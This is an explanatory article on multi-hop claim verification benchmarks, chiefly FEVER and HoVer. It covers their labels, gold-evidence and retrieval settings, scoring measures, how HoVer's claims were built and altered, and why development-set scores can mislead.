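# Multi-hop claim verification: what it tests, and why scores with gold evidence can mislead

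## Claims, evidence and the settings in which a verifier is tested

Multi-hop claim verification is a natural language processing task in which a program, called a verifier, reads a claim of one or more checkable sentences and decides whether a collection of documents supports it. The verifier returns a label, called a verdict. The task is multi-hop when the facts that settle the claim lie in two or more documents, usually Wikipedia articles. Researchers pursue it mainly as a step towards automatic fact-checking.

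The parts of the task are easier to see when one document is enough. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave their annotators the example claim "Schindler's List received no awards". The FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset set the format for most later work and comes with about 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. The verifier first has to find the film's page, then pick out the sentence that bears on the claim: "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards (out of twelve nominations)". Finally, it has to compare the sentence with the claim. "It" is the film, an Academy Award is an award, and seven is more than none, so the evidence refutes the claim.

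Most systems find documents, select sentences, and then give a verdict. Researchers usually call the last step natural language inference or textual entailment. The earlier steps can be harder because the evidence need not resemble the claim. For example, a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" without mentioning Fiji.

Thorne and colleagues built a first system on this plan. It selected the five pages closest to the claim in wording, then the five closest sentences from those pages. On the development set, the part of the data reserved for tuning, the five pages contained all the necessary evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed any. The five sentences contained all of it for 44.22%. The team also examined 961 of the system's failures by hand. In 58.27% of them, the system had found no correct evidence, and in 13.84% it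 had found suitable evidence but misjudged it.

### FEVER and its three labels

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims from it, each about a single fact. They also altered claims by rephrasing them, negating them, swapping one part for something similar or dissimilar, or making them more specific or more general. "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Obama has never been to the UK before". In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each claim one of three labels. For SUPPORTED and REFUTED, they also had to mark the sentences that justified the choice. NOT ENOUGH INFO was for claims that Wikipedia could neither support nor refute. Five people labelled each claim in a sample of 7,506, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

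Thorne and colleagues told annotators to judge each claim as if they had only the selected sentences to go on, so a label applies to a claim and its evidence together. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so the right label is NOT ENOUGH INFO. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied Shakira citizenship would change the label to REFUTED.

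Whether the claim is true in the world is a separate matter. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words TRUE and FALSE because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Yin and Roth (2018), who introduced *TwoWingOS*, an early system for FEVER, say more bluntly that verification "will not tell us the absolute truth" of a claim, only whether a given text collection supports it. Pages within a collection can also contradict each other. In FEVER, one Wikipedia page listed Pakistan's economy as the 41st largest by GDP, and another listed it as the 42nd.

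*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset made from edits to Wikipedia. It provides the clearest demonstration that changing the evidence can change a claim's label. One claim puts sales of the Toyota Prius below 5 million units and above 65.5% of the company's worldwide sales. The older version of the Wikipedia sentence supports the claim, with figures of 4.7 million and 66.8%, while the revised version refutes it, with 5.264 million and 65.4%. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) counts 5,227 pairs in VitaminC's test data where the same claim has two different labels only because a number in the evidence changed.

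The NOT ENOUGH INFO label is especially vulnerable to this, since it can mean only that nobody found the right sentence. After the 2018 FEVER competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that the competing systems had returned. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports annotations for 618 claims, of which 44 moved from NOT ENOUGH INFO to SUPPORTED and 43 from NOT ENOUGH INFO to REFUTED.

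### What the figure of 87% counts

Some FEVER claims need evidence from more than one Wikipedia page, such as "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The page on the riots places them in Los Angeles County, and the page on the county gives its rank. Such claims are a minority, but later papers disagree about what the usual figure of about 87% for the majority measures. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a benchmark of claims with two to four supporting articles, reports that more than 87% of FEVER's claims need information from a single Wikipedia article. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) repeats this. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) gives 87% as the share of claims whose evidence is one sentence.

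The FEVER paper supports the first version. It reports that 12.15% of claims have evidence from several pages, so 87.85% have evidence from one page at most. Another 16.82% figure covers claims that require several sentences together, so about 83% would require one sentence at most.

The FEVER paper does not say whether its percentages include the roughly 26% of claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, which have no annotated evidence. Yin and Roth counted the evidence sets and found that about 16.3% cover more than one page and roughly 28% cover more than one sentence. *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) gives a sentence figure of 27.3%, among development claims that have evidence. If 12.15% is a share of all claims, it is about 16.5% of those with evidence, close to Yin and Roth's count for pages. The sentence figures agree less closely (16.82% becomes about 23%), perhaps because the counts treat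 alternative pieces of evidence differently. On any of these counts, the 87% cannot refer to sentences, and FEVER mostly tests whether a verifier can check a claim against one page.

### Five settings for one claim

The Rodney King claim is convenient for comparing test settings because its evidence is two sentences from two pages. An experimenter can give the verifier no evidence, exactly those two sentences, or something in between. Evidence that annotators marked is called gold evidence, and some papers call a test that supplies it an oracle setting.

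| Setting | What the verifier is given | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | The claim about the riots and nothing else | Guess from the wording, or from what it remembers |
| Gold sentences | The claim, the sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the sentence that gives the county's rank | Judge the claim against the two sentences |
| Gold documents | The claim and the full introductions of both pages | Find the two sentences, then judge |
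| Gold plus distracting passages | The claim and both introductions, shuffled among passages from other pages | Work out which passages matter, find the sentences, then judge |
| Open retrieval | The claim and access to the whole Wikipedia collection | Find the pages and the sentences, then judge |

The setting with distracting passages comes from question answering. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of questions that draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. One setting mixes these two gold paragraphs with eight others, retrieved by using the question as a search query, so the distractors tend to share words with the question. The other setting, called full wiki, is a form of open retrieval that supplies the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

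Papers use different names for these settings. Pan and colleagues distinguish gold evidence, "open-book" (open retrieval) and "closed-book" settings. In the closed-book setting, a language model has no documents and must rely on what it learned in training, as in the run without retrieval that *GraphCheck* (2025) reports. The input is the same as in a claim-only test, but a closed-book test is meant to measure stored knowledge, while a claim-only test is meant to show whether the claim's wording contains clues to the label. The two are hard to separate with a large language model, since a correct verdict on the Rodney King claim might come from the claim's phrasing or from what the model learned about the 1992 riots.

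The term "gold evidence" is also ambiguous. Pan and colleagues define it as a set of documents, while other experiments supply only the marked sentences. Thorne and colleagues tested a neural model that matches words in the claim with words in the evidence. On FEVER's development set, its verdicts were right for 80.82% of claims with gold sentences, 63.68% with gold documents and 52.09% with sentences the system had retrieved itself. More than half of the drop from 80.82% to 52.09% occurs when gold documents replace gold sentences, before the verifier has to search for any pages.

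Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO have no gold sentences, which further complicates the gold settings. Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes. The scores above come from a model trained with a sentence from the page nearest to the claim. When they used a random Wikipedia sentence instead, accuracy with gold sentences rose to 88.00%, but accuracy with retrieved sentences fell to 50.37%. A random sentence usually has nothing to do with the claim, so a verifier can learn to spot the mismatch without learning to recognise when related evidence is insufficient.

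### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It can overstate a verifier's ability when one label is more common than the other. For example, if a test has eight SUPPORTED claims and two REFUTED claims, a verifier that always answers SUPPORTED scores 80% without identifying either refuted claim.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately and averaging. For one label, precision is the share of the verifier's verdicts with that label that are right, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that it catches. F1 combines the two:

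F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For SUPPORTED, the verifier in the example has a precision of 8/10 and a recall of 8/8, so its F1 is 0.89. It identifies none of the refuted claims, so its F1 for REFUTED is 0 by convention. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.44. A second verifier that gets seven of the eight supported claims and one of the two refuted claims right would also have an accuracy of 80%, but its F1 would be 0.875 for SUPPORTED and 0.5 for REFUTED, for a macro F1 of 0.69.

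On a test split evenly between two labels, random guessing scores about 50% on both accuracy and macro F1, while giving the same answer every time scores 50% on accuracy and only 33% on macro F1. A macro F1 in the low fifties is therefore close to guessing. Papers on the same benchmark do not always report the same measure. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy for their verdicts and Pan and colleagues report macro F1, so readers cannot compare their numbers directly.

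Neither measure depends on the evidence a system returns. FEVER adds the FEVER score, which gives credit for a correct SUPPORTED or REFUTED verdict only if the system also returns at least one complete set of sentences that justify it. The first FEVER system labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required. NOT ENOUGH INFO verdicts need no evidence, so a system that gives that verdict for every claim still scores one third on FEVER's evenly balanced test set.

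### Why experimenters supply the evidence

Gold evidence is still in common use. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) supply it in *ReflectFact*, a method in which a language model checks its own reasoning steps, because they study comprehension and reasoning rather than retrieval. That is a fair reason, since when a system fails in open retrieval, you cannot tell from the score alone whether it missed the page or misread it. *CRAVE* (2025), another language-model method, reports results with gold evidence but adds an open-book test because nobody checking a real claim has gold evidence in advance. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) runs all its experiments open-book for a similar reason.

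Supplying the evidence tests the verdict on its own, but it does not show how the verifier reached it. Given the two gold sentences about Los Angeles, a verifier could take the county's name from one and look up its rank in the other. It could also get the same score by answering SUPPORTED because the two sentences together contain most of the words in the claim.

Results from the 2018 competition hint that a verdict score may depend little on reading sentences together. According to Thorne and colleagues, the winning system joined its evidence sentences into one text before judging the claim, while the runner-up, from University College London, compared each sentence with the claim separately and then merged the results. Their FEVER scores were 64.21% and 62.52%. The systems also differed in other ways, and most claims in the dataset need only one sentence, so there is seldom anything to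 combine. A benchmark made entirely of claims that need several documents should be different, and many papers treat it that way, but that depends on what a high score with gold evidence shows about combining facts.

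## What makes a claim multi-hop

HoVer, a benchmark of claims with two to four supporting articles each, counts hops by the number of those articles, so a 3-hop claim has three. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about a racing driver that they extend from two hops to four. The 2-hop version is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series and that Ford introduced the Fusion for the 2006 model year. Carpentier's Wikipedia page covers the driving, and the car's page covers the model year.

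The 3-hop form replaces Carpentier's name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so the reader also needs the page on that season of CART, an American open-wheel racing series. Each of the three 4-hop forms replaces one more name with a description. In one, the Ford Fusion becomes the model that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives. In another, the season becomes the one that ended with the 1997 Marlboro 500. In the last, NASCAR becomes the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway, a track in California. The extra page the reader needs is the one on Bayne, the race or the track, respectively.

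### The same driver in both places

Leaving the model year aside, the 3-hop claim has this logical form:

∃x [ Rookie(x, 1997 CART season) ∧ Drives(x, Ford Fusion, Sprint Cup) ]

In words, there is an x such that x was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season and x drives the Ford Fusion in the Sprint Cup. Only one driver holds the title, so only one x can fit. What matters is that the same x appears in both conditions. Suppose a verifier instead checks that someone was Rookie of the Year and that someone drives the car:

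[ ∃x Rookie(x, 1997 CART season) ] ∧ [ ∃y Drives(y, Ford Fusion, Sprint Cup) ]

This is a weaker statement, because x and y can be different people. Bayne also drove a Ford Fusion in the series, now called the NASCAR Cup Series. The pages on the 1997 season and on Bayne would therefore satisfy both checks, even if Carpentier had never driven a Fusion. To establish the claim, a reader has to take Carpentier's name from the season's page and check that he drives a Fusion. This requires composition, meaning that the content of one piece of evidence determines what another piece must show.

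*A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a HoVer claim that can wrongly pass when its parts are checked separately. The claim is that a daughter of Christopher founded a school and that his sister Kathleen was principal of the same school. In the evidence, the daughter, Elizabeth, founded St Hugh's College, but Kathleen was principal of Somerville. Each half of the claim matches the evidence if "the school" can mean a different college each time, but no single college fits both. Huang and colleagues exclude such matches by requiring that one assignment of real entities to the unknowns make every fact in the claim match a fact in the evidence. They also require different unknowns to stand for different entities, which ordinary logic does not.

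The formula does not fix the order of the search. *GraphCheck* gives the example of a claim that a musician in Tall Birds is a percussionist for a band from Issaquah, Washington. The claim names neither the musician (Davey Brozowski) nor the Issaquah band (Modest Mouse). Starting with the Issaquah band is probably easier, since a search for "Tall Birds" can also return pages about birds. Either way, the reader has to use one answer to find or check the other.

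### Bridges, comparisons and conjunctions

Yang and colleagues call an entity like Carpentier a bridge entity. Their example is Thom Yorke in a question that asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The 3-hop Ford Fusion claim has a bridge entity, but the 2-hop claim does not, because it names both the driver and the car:

Drives(Carpentier, Ford Fusion, Sprint Cup) ∧ Introduced(Ford Fusion, 2006)

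Some 2-hop claims in HoVer join two facts that can be checked independently, and the claim holds if both are true. Checking a plain conjunction like this takes separate lookups but no composition. It would fail a rule of thumb in *BRIEF* (2024), a study of multi-hop question answering, that a bridge entity must not appear in the question. Other 2-hop claims in HoVer do have a bridge, such as the unnamed band in "Telos was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis".

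HoVer's annotators wrote the 2-hop claims from HotpotQA questions and their answers, which can remove the need for composition. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 HotpotQA questions, 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity first, and 15 asked for something that satisfied several properties. One of the 15 was "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" A claim that includes the answer, Dave Parker, leaves two facts that can be checked independently, that he played for the Pirates and that he had the nickname. A claim written from a bridge question usually still requires composition. One bridge question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for, and a claim that includes the answer, the Sacramento Kings, still doesn't name the player.

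Comparisons made up another 27 of the 100 questions. They usually name both things to be compared, so a reader can look them up in either order. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) leaves them out for this reason. But the verdict may still depend on both pages together. To check that Arthur Conan Doyle was born before Penelope Lively, for example, a reader can look up the two birth years separately but needs both to judge the claim.

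Other comparisons are conjunctions. The claim that *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines is refuted if either one is not. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) sorted HotpotQA's comparison questions by rule and classed 45% as always multi-hop, 36% as multi-hop only in some contexts, and 17% as answerable from one paragraph. Their rules put both the magazine question and questions about whether two companies are in the same state in the sometimes-multi-hop group. That seems too lenient for the companies, since knowing one company's state does not normally tell you the other's. "In the same state" has the same logical form as the rookie claim, with an unnamed state in place of the unnamed driver.

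Many claims mix these kinds. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) includes a question about whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The reader has to identify each director from the film's page, find each director's nationality, and compare the two.

### Documents, sentences and steps

Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the definition of a hop "ambiguous in itself". Depending on the dataset, a hop can be a move between documents, between passages of one document, or between single facts. Counting different units often gives different numbers of hops for the same question. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* was released. It has two supporting paragraphs and five supporting sentences, but the reasoning takes about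 two steps: identify the member, Andrew Wood, and then find his earlier band, Malfunkshun.

Verifying a claim can also take more steps than documents. Pan and colleagues use the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. Their system checks Cameron's birthplace, finds the film's director, checks the director's birthplace, and combines the two results. These four steps would usually require three Wikipedia pages. Of the three lookups, only the check on the director's birthplace depends on an earlier one, because it needs the director's name.

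Steps are harder to count than documents because there is no single correct way to divide up the reasoning. Pan and colleagues generate several programs for the same claim and take a majority vote. The steps also may not be stated in the claim. "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop" mentions no dates, but checking it means finding out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) count hops as reasoning steps in *MuSiQue*, a dataset of questions built from simpler ones. The question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three steps: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound. Someone who already knows that Belfast uses the pound needs only the first step.

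### What an edge means

Jiang and colleagues represent each HoVer claim as a reasoning graph. Each node is a supporting document, and each edge is a hyperlink or a comparison between two titles. The 3-hop Ford Fusion claim forms a chain, with Carpentier's page in the middle. Adding a fourth document to either end makes a longer chain, and attaching it to Carpentier's page instead makes a star.

In *MuSiQue*, an edge is an arrow from one step to another step that needs the first step's answer. The table applies both ideas to the Ford Fusion claims.

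| Form of the claim | Documents in HoVer's graph | Checks that need an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | Ford Fusion – Carpentier | None |
| 3-hop | Ford Fusion – Carpentier – 1997 CART season | Whether the rookie drives a Fusion |
| 4-hop, with Bayne | Bayne – Ford Fusion – Carpentier – 1997 CART season | The model year of Bayne's car; whether the rookie drives the same model |
| 4-hop, with the Marlboro 500 | Ford Fusion – Carpentier – 1997 CART season – Marlboro 500 | Who was rookie in that season; whether that rookie drives a Fusion |
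| 4-hop, with the Saugus Speedway | Carpentier in the centre, joined to Ford Fusion, 1997 CART season and Saugus Speedway | Whether the rookie drives a Fusion in that group's series |

The 2-hop graph has an edge even though neither check needs the other. The graphs for the Bayne and Marlboro 500 claims are both chains of four documents, but the claims require different reasoning. For the Marlboro 500 claim, a reader who starts from the race has to find the season first, then the rookie, and only then can check the car. For the Bayne claim, the reader can identify the car and the rookie separately and combine them at the end. HoVer's graphs show how the documents connect, which is useful for studying retrieval, but they don't show which conclusions depend on which.

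### Four hard cases

Suppose Carpentier's own page also mentioned the 1997 rookie title. The season's page would then be redundant, and two of the claim's three supporting documents would be enough to settle it. Mavi and colleagues warn dataset builders about this problem, using a question about who was US president in the year the Second World War began. One text may date the war and another may name the president in 1939, but a third may contain both facts. *HopWeaver* (2025), a method for generating multi-hop questions, excludes such cases. It treats a question as a path from entity to entity and allows no single document to connect entities that are not neighbours on the path. Whether a question meets this definition depends on the document collection as well as the question's wording.

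General knowledge can also supply a missing piece. One HoVer claim places two private schools in Pennsylvania. The evidence identifies them as Middlebury College and Northwestern University, which are in Vermont and Illinois. Most American readers would reject the claim, but Jiang and colleagues treat the geography as external knowledge, which makes the choice between REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO ambiguous. They let annotators use word meanings, such as a team's captain being its leader, and common sense, such as a person having only one birthplace. Mavi and colleagues suggest that a commonsense step could count as a hop, though their formal definition leaves it out, as does HoVer's hop count.

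A description in a claim can fit more than one thing. One 3-hop claim in HoVer describes "The film Roger Yuan appeared in" as an American director's debut, but Yuan's page lists four films, including *Shanghai Noon* and *Skyfall*. If "the film" means there must be exactly one, the claim fails. HoVer labels it SUPPORTED because *Shanghai Noon* fits, so the annotators evidently read it as "there is a film". On this reading, one suitable film is enough to support the claim, and a verifier that checks only *Skyfall* will get the wrong verdict. Refuting the claim would require ruling out every film Yuan appeared in.

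A single false detail can make a multi-hop claim easy to reject. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write each claim as a list of conditions joined by "and", so one false condition refutes the whole claim. In their example from HoVer, the claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, inaugurated in July 2011. The games began in December 2011, so the claim is false whether or not he won the medal. If the 3-hop Ford Fusion claim gave the model year as 2009, the car's page would be enough to reject it. A reader needs all three supporting documents to support the original claim, but may need fewer to reject an altered version.

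A contradicted detail does not necessarily refute a claim when it is part of a description. Jiang and colleagues consider the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, with evidence that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film came out in 2008, but this does not affect the example.) "English" contradicts "American", but Bale could have starred in another 2010 film by an American director, so the evidence does not refute the claim. HoVer avoids this problem by merging REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO into NOT-SUPPORTED in its final labels.

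### The claim, the evidence or the reader

Min and colleagues describe multi-hop reasoning as "a characteristic of both the question and the provided evidence". One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The wording calls for two steps, identifying the animal (the bonobo) and then finding its former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", without learning anything about the reserve. If more of the paragraphs were about animals, the same question could require both steps.

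A verifier may have to check details in a claim that a reader could ignore in a question. Min and colleagues found that 26 of 100 bridge questions contained conditions that weren't needed to find the answer. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has only one founder, so a reader can find the name without the description. In a claim, the description could be false, so a verifier has to check it.

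Readers can reach a verdict on the same claim and evidence in different ways. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a question about a country that became independent when the Cold War began. A model can separately find the only sentence about the start of the Cold War and the only sentence about a country's independence. It then has both supporting facts and the right answer, India, without comparing the years.

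The wording of a claim therefore determines whether it contains a shared unknown, while the number of documents needed also depends on the collection, and composition depends on what a particular reader does. HoVer's hop count counts only supporting documents. A verifier that gets the 3-hop Ford Fusion claim right may have followed Carpentier from one page to another, or it may have found a rookie and a Ford driver without checking that they were the same person.

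## How HoVer and similar benchmarks are built and split

To build HoVer, Jiang and colleagues started with about 12,000 question-answer pairs from HotpotQA. They paid workers on Appen, a crowdsourcing platform, to turn the pairs into claims, extend some of the claims to more documents, alter many of them and label the results. The dataset has 26,171 claims. Its evidence comes from the introductions of 5.2 million Wikipedia pages, as they stood in October 2017.

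### From two documents to four

In the first step, a worker combined a HotpotQA question and its answer into one sentence without adding or omitting information. For example, "Telos was an album by a band who formed in what city?", with the answer "Indianapolis", became the claim that Telos was an album by a band who formed in Indianapolis. Three more workers checked each claim, and the team kept it if at least two found it valid and faithful to the original pair. The team automatically labeled these 2-hop claims SUPPORTED. No worker compared them with Wikipedia, so the labels depend on HotpotQA's answers being right.

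One 2-hop claim is that *Shanghai Noon* was the directorial debut of an American whose other credits include *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and *Marmaduke*. Its supporting documents are the pages on the film and on its director, Tom Dey. To add a third document, the team picked a supporting document whose title appeared in the claim and searched for articles that linked to it. They excluded any article whose title already appeared in the text of a supporting document. A worker then chose one of up to five candidates and replaced the title in the claim with a description based on a sentence from that article. The page on the actor Roger Yuan mentions *Shanghai Noon*, so the film's title became "The film Roger Yuan appeared in". The sentence from Yuan's page was added to the claim's supporting sentences.

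Jiang and colleagues call this Method 1 and used it for all the 3-hop claims. For the 4-hop claims they also used Method 2, which replaces an entity that is linked in a supporting document but is not the title of one. For example, they replaced NASCAR with the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway. In a chain of three documents, the middle document's title is no longer in the claim, so Method 1 can add a fourth document only at the ends. Method 2 can attach the fourth document to the middle one, forming a star.

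Workers had to include the new article's title in the claim, unless that title contained the name they were replacing. Method 1 therefore removes one title and adds another. The 2-hop Ford Fusion claim names both of its supporting documents. The 3-hop claim names the car and the 1997 CART season but not Carpentier's page. The 4-hop claims with Trevor Bayne and the Marlboro 500 still name only two of their four documents. The 4-hop claim with the Saugus Speedway, made by Method 2, names all but Carpentier's page. A search for words in the claim can find the named pages more easily, so the evidence for some 4-hop claims can be much harder to find than for others.

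Workers did not always follow the instructions. In the 4-hop version of the *Shanghai Noon* claim, Roger Yuan stars in two films, *Once Upon a Time in Vietnam* and an unnamed one that was the American director's debut. The added article, on the Vietnamese film, mentions Yuan, so the worker was presumably meant to replace Yuan's name, but it is still there. The claim counts as one hop longer than the 3-hop version, but the fourth document only adds a separate fact to check, not a further unknown.

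### How the team altered the claims

Every claim created up to this point is true, apart from mistakes. Jiang and colleagues altered these claims in the ways shown below to produce ones that the evidence does not support.

| Change | Who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | A worker added information | "the artist Ossian Elgström studied with" became "the muralist Ossian Elgström studied with" |
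| More general | A worker removed information | "in 1907" became "in the early 1900s" |
| Word substitution | A language model replaced one or two ordinary words | "songwriter" became "producer" |
| Entity substitution | A program replaced a name with another of the same type | "an American film director" became "a Danish film director" |
| Negation | A worker reversed the meaning | "the true creature" became "the imaginary creature" |

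An altered claim may still be supported. Making a true claim more general should leave it true. For example, someone who studied with an artist in 1907 also did so in the early 1900s. Making a claim more specific adds a detail that the evidence may or may not confirm, and the instructions discouraged workers from looking the detail up. Altered claims therefore could not be labeled until the next stage.

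Workers who made claims more specific or more general could not change the titles of supporting documents, because the altered claim was meant to need the same evidence as the original. They also could not change place names. Replacing Manhattan with New York, for example, would require the reader to know that Manhattan is in New York. These rules keep the same documents attached to the claim, but they do not guarantee that a reader needs all of them. Dey's page alone is enough to reject the "Danish" version of the *Shanghai Noon* claim, because it lists the credits in the claim and identifies Dey as American.

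People kept reusing the same few words when making substitutions, so the team used BERT, a language model from 2018, for word substitution. They accepted a replacement only if it was not a form of the original word and was moderately close to it in meaning, with a cosine similarity between 0.7 and 0.8 (1 would mean the model represents the two words alike). Only 500 claims made this way passed validation and labelling, less than 2% of the dataset.

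For entity substitution, the team took replacements from HotpotQA's distracting paragraphs. One replacement put the *New York Times* among a director's credits, which looks wrong even to someone who has seen no evidence. The team was more careful with negation, since verifiers trained on FEVER had learned to associate words such as "not" with REFUTED. HoVer includes negated versions of 2-hop claims only, and 60% of the negated claims contain no explicit negation word.

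### Five votes and two labels

Five workers then labelled each altered 2-hop claim and every 3-hop and 4-hop claim as SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO, using only the supporting sentences. The team kept a claim if at least three workers agreed. The other 2,222 claims had votes split 2–2–1.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for HoVer and 0.68 for FEVER. Jiang and colleagues report HoVer's figure as the result of keeping only claims with a majority label, so it probably describes only those claims, and agreement before the filter would have been lower. Majority labels can also conflict. A 3-hop claim about Roger Yuan became NOT-SUPPORTED when a worker changed "appeared in" to "starred in", because Yuan's page says only that he appeared in *Shanghai Noon*. But a 4-hop claim that he starred in a Vietnamese film "and another film" is labeled SUPPORTED, although the other film is *Shanghai Noon*.

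Most of the disagreement was about whether a claim was refuted or merely unproven. The claim about Christian Bale and an American director is one such case. In a second example, the claim has the actor Emilia Fox "educated at Blandford Forum in Blandford, Dorset", while Fox's page gives Bryanston School in Blandford. Jiang and colleagues point out that Fox could have attended both. (Blandford Forum is in fact the town's full name, which makes the claim more nearly right than either label suggests.)

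To measure the problem, the team had another annotator label 100 claims. The new labels matched the majority labels for 63% of the claims, and for 90% once the team merged REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO into NOT-SUPPORTED. So 27 of the 37 disagreements were between those two labels. The team adopted the merged label for the whole dataset.

The merger made the labels more reliable but removed a distinction that matters in fact-checking, between claims the evidence contradicts and claims it cannot settle. A verifier that mistakes a gap in the evidence for a contradiction still gets full credit for answering NOT-SUPPORTED. One advantage of HoVer over FEVER is that it provides evidence sentences for every claim, including those that workers thought the evidence could not settle. In a gold-evidence test, the verifier therefore always receives sentences related to the claim and cannot identify a NOT-SUPPORTED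 claim merely from missing or off-topic evidence.

### Training and development sets with different label shares

Jiang and colleagues divided the claims as follows. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of claims labelled SUPPORTED.

| Split | Hops | SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | Total | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 6,496 | 2,556 | 9,052 | 72% |
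| Training | 3 | 3,271 | 2,813 | 6,084 | 54% |
| Training | 4 | 1,256 | 1,779 | 3,035 | 41% |
| Training | All | 11,023 | 7,148 | 18,171 | 61% |
| Development | 2 | 521 | 605 | 1,126 | 46% |
| Development | 3 | 968 | 867 | 1,835 | 53% |
| Development | 4 | 511 | 528 | 1,039 | 49% |
| Development | All | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Test | All | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% |

In the training set, a claim's hop count is a clue to its label. Most 2-hop claims are supported, probably because the unaltered ones received that label automatically, and most 4-hop claims are not. A verifier can use this clue without being given the hop count, because claims with more hops tend to be longer. The average claim has 19.0 tokens (words or pieces of words) at two hops, 24.2 at three and 31.6 at four, and most of the longer claims have more than one sentence.

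Hop count barely helps predict the label on the development set. A verifier that always gave the more common training label for a claim's hop count (SUPPORTED for two and three hops, NOT-SUPPORTED for four) would be right for 63.5% of the training claims but only 50.4% of the development claims. Jiang and colleagues' claim-only model reached 63.7% on the development set, so it must have used something in the claims other than hop count.

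The mismatch can still distort comparisons between hop counts. The share of supported claims falls by 26 percentage points from training to development for 2-hop claims, but by only one point for 3-hop claims. A verifier trained on HoVer may therefore lean towards SUPPORTED on 2-hop claims and lose accuracy there because of the label shares rather than its reasoning. This may partly explain why the team's own model, given gold evidence, did better on 3-hop claims than on 2-hop ones. Verifiers that use few or no HoVer examples have less chance to learn the training shares.

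FEVER has the same kind of split. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), 55% of FEVER's training claims are SUPPORTED, while the development and test sets have 6,666 claims for each of the three labels. HoVer's sets also differ in hop count, with 2-hop claims making up half of the training set but 28% of the development set, so a single score for the whole development set depends most on 3-hop claims.

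### Why papers report development scores

HoVer's website provides the test claims without their labels, and researchers email their predictions to the team for scoring. The leaderboard lists two systems, the original baseline from October 2020 and a Stanford system from May 2021. It reports the HoVer score, the share of claims for which a system gives the correct verdict and retrieves at least one supporting sentence from every supporting document. For a claim with k hops, only the first k + 1 retrieved documents count, and only the top two sentences from each, so a system cannot raise its score by returning everything it finds.

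The hidden test set withholds the gold evidence as well as the labels, so gold-evidence experiments can't use it. Atanasova and colleagues give this as a reason for testing on the development set, and they set aside 10% of the training claims to tune their models. Pan and colleagues, *CRAVE* and *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also report development results. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* has a language model summarise the gold evidence and check the parts of a claim separately. Several of these papers call the same 4,000 development claims the validation set.

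Public labels make it easy to overestimate a method. Researchers can try several prompts or settings on the development claims, keep the best and report its score on those same claims. Jiang and colleagues used development results to choose settings, though they also reported a score on the hidden test set. Large language models add another risk because the labelled claims have been on the web since 2020 and could be in a model's training data.

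Some papers use only part of the set. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025), which represents claims as graphs of entities, samples 200 claims for each hop count, with balanced labels, to reduce computing costs. At an accuracy of around 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points for 200 claims, compared with 2.2 for all 1,835 3-hop claims. A lead of three or four points over a method tested on another sample could easily be due to chance.

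### FEVEROUS, PolitiHop and EX-FEVER

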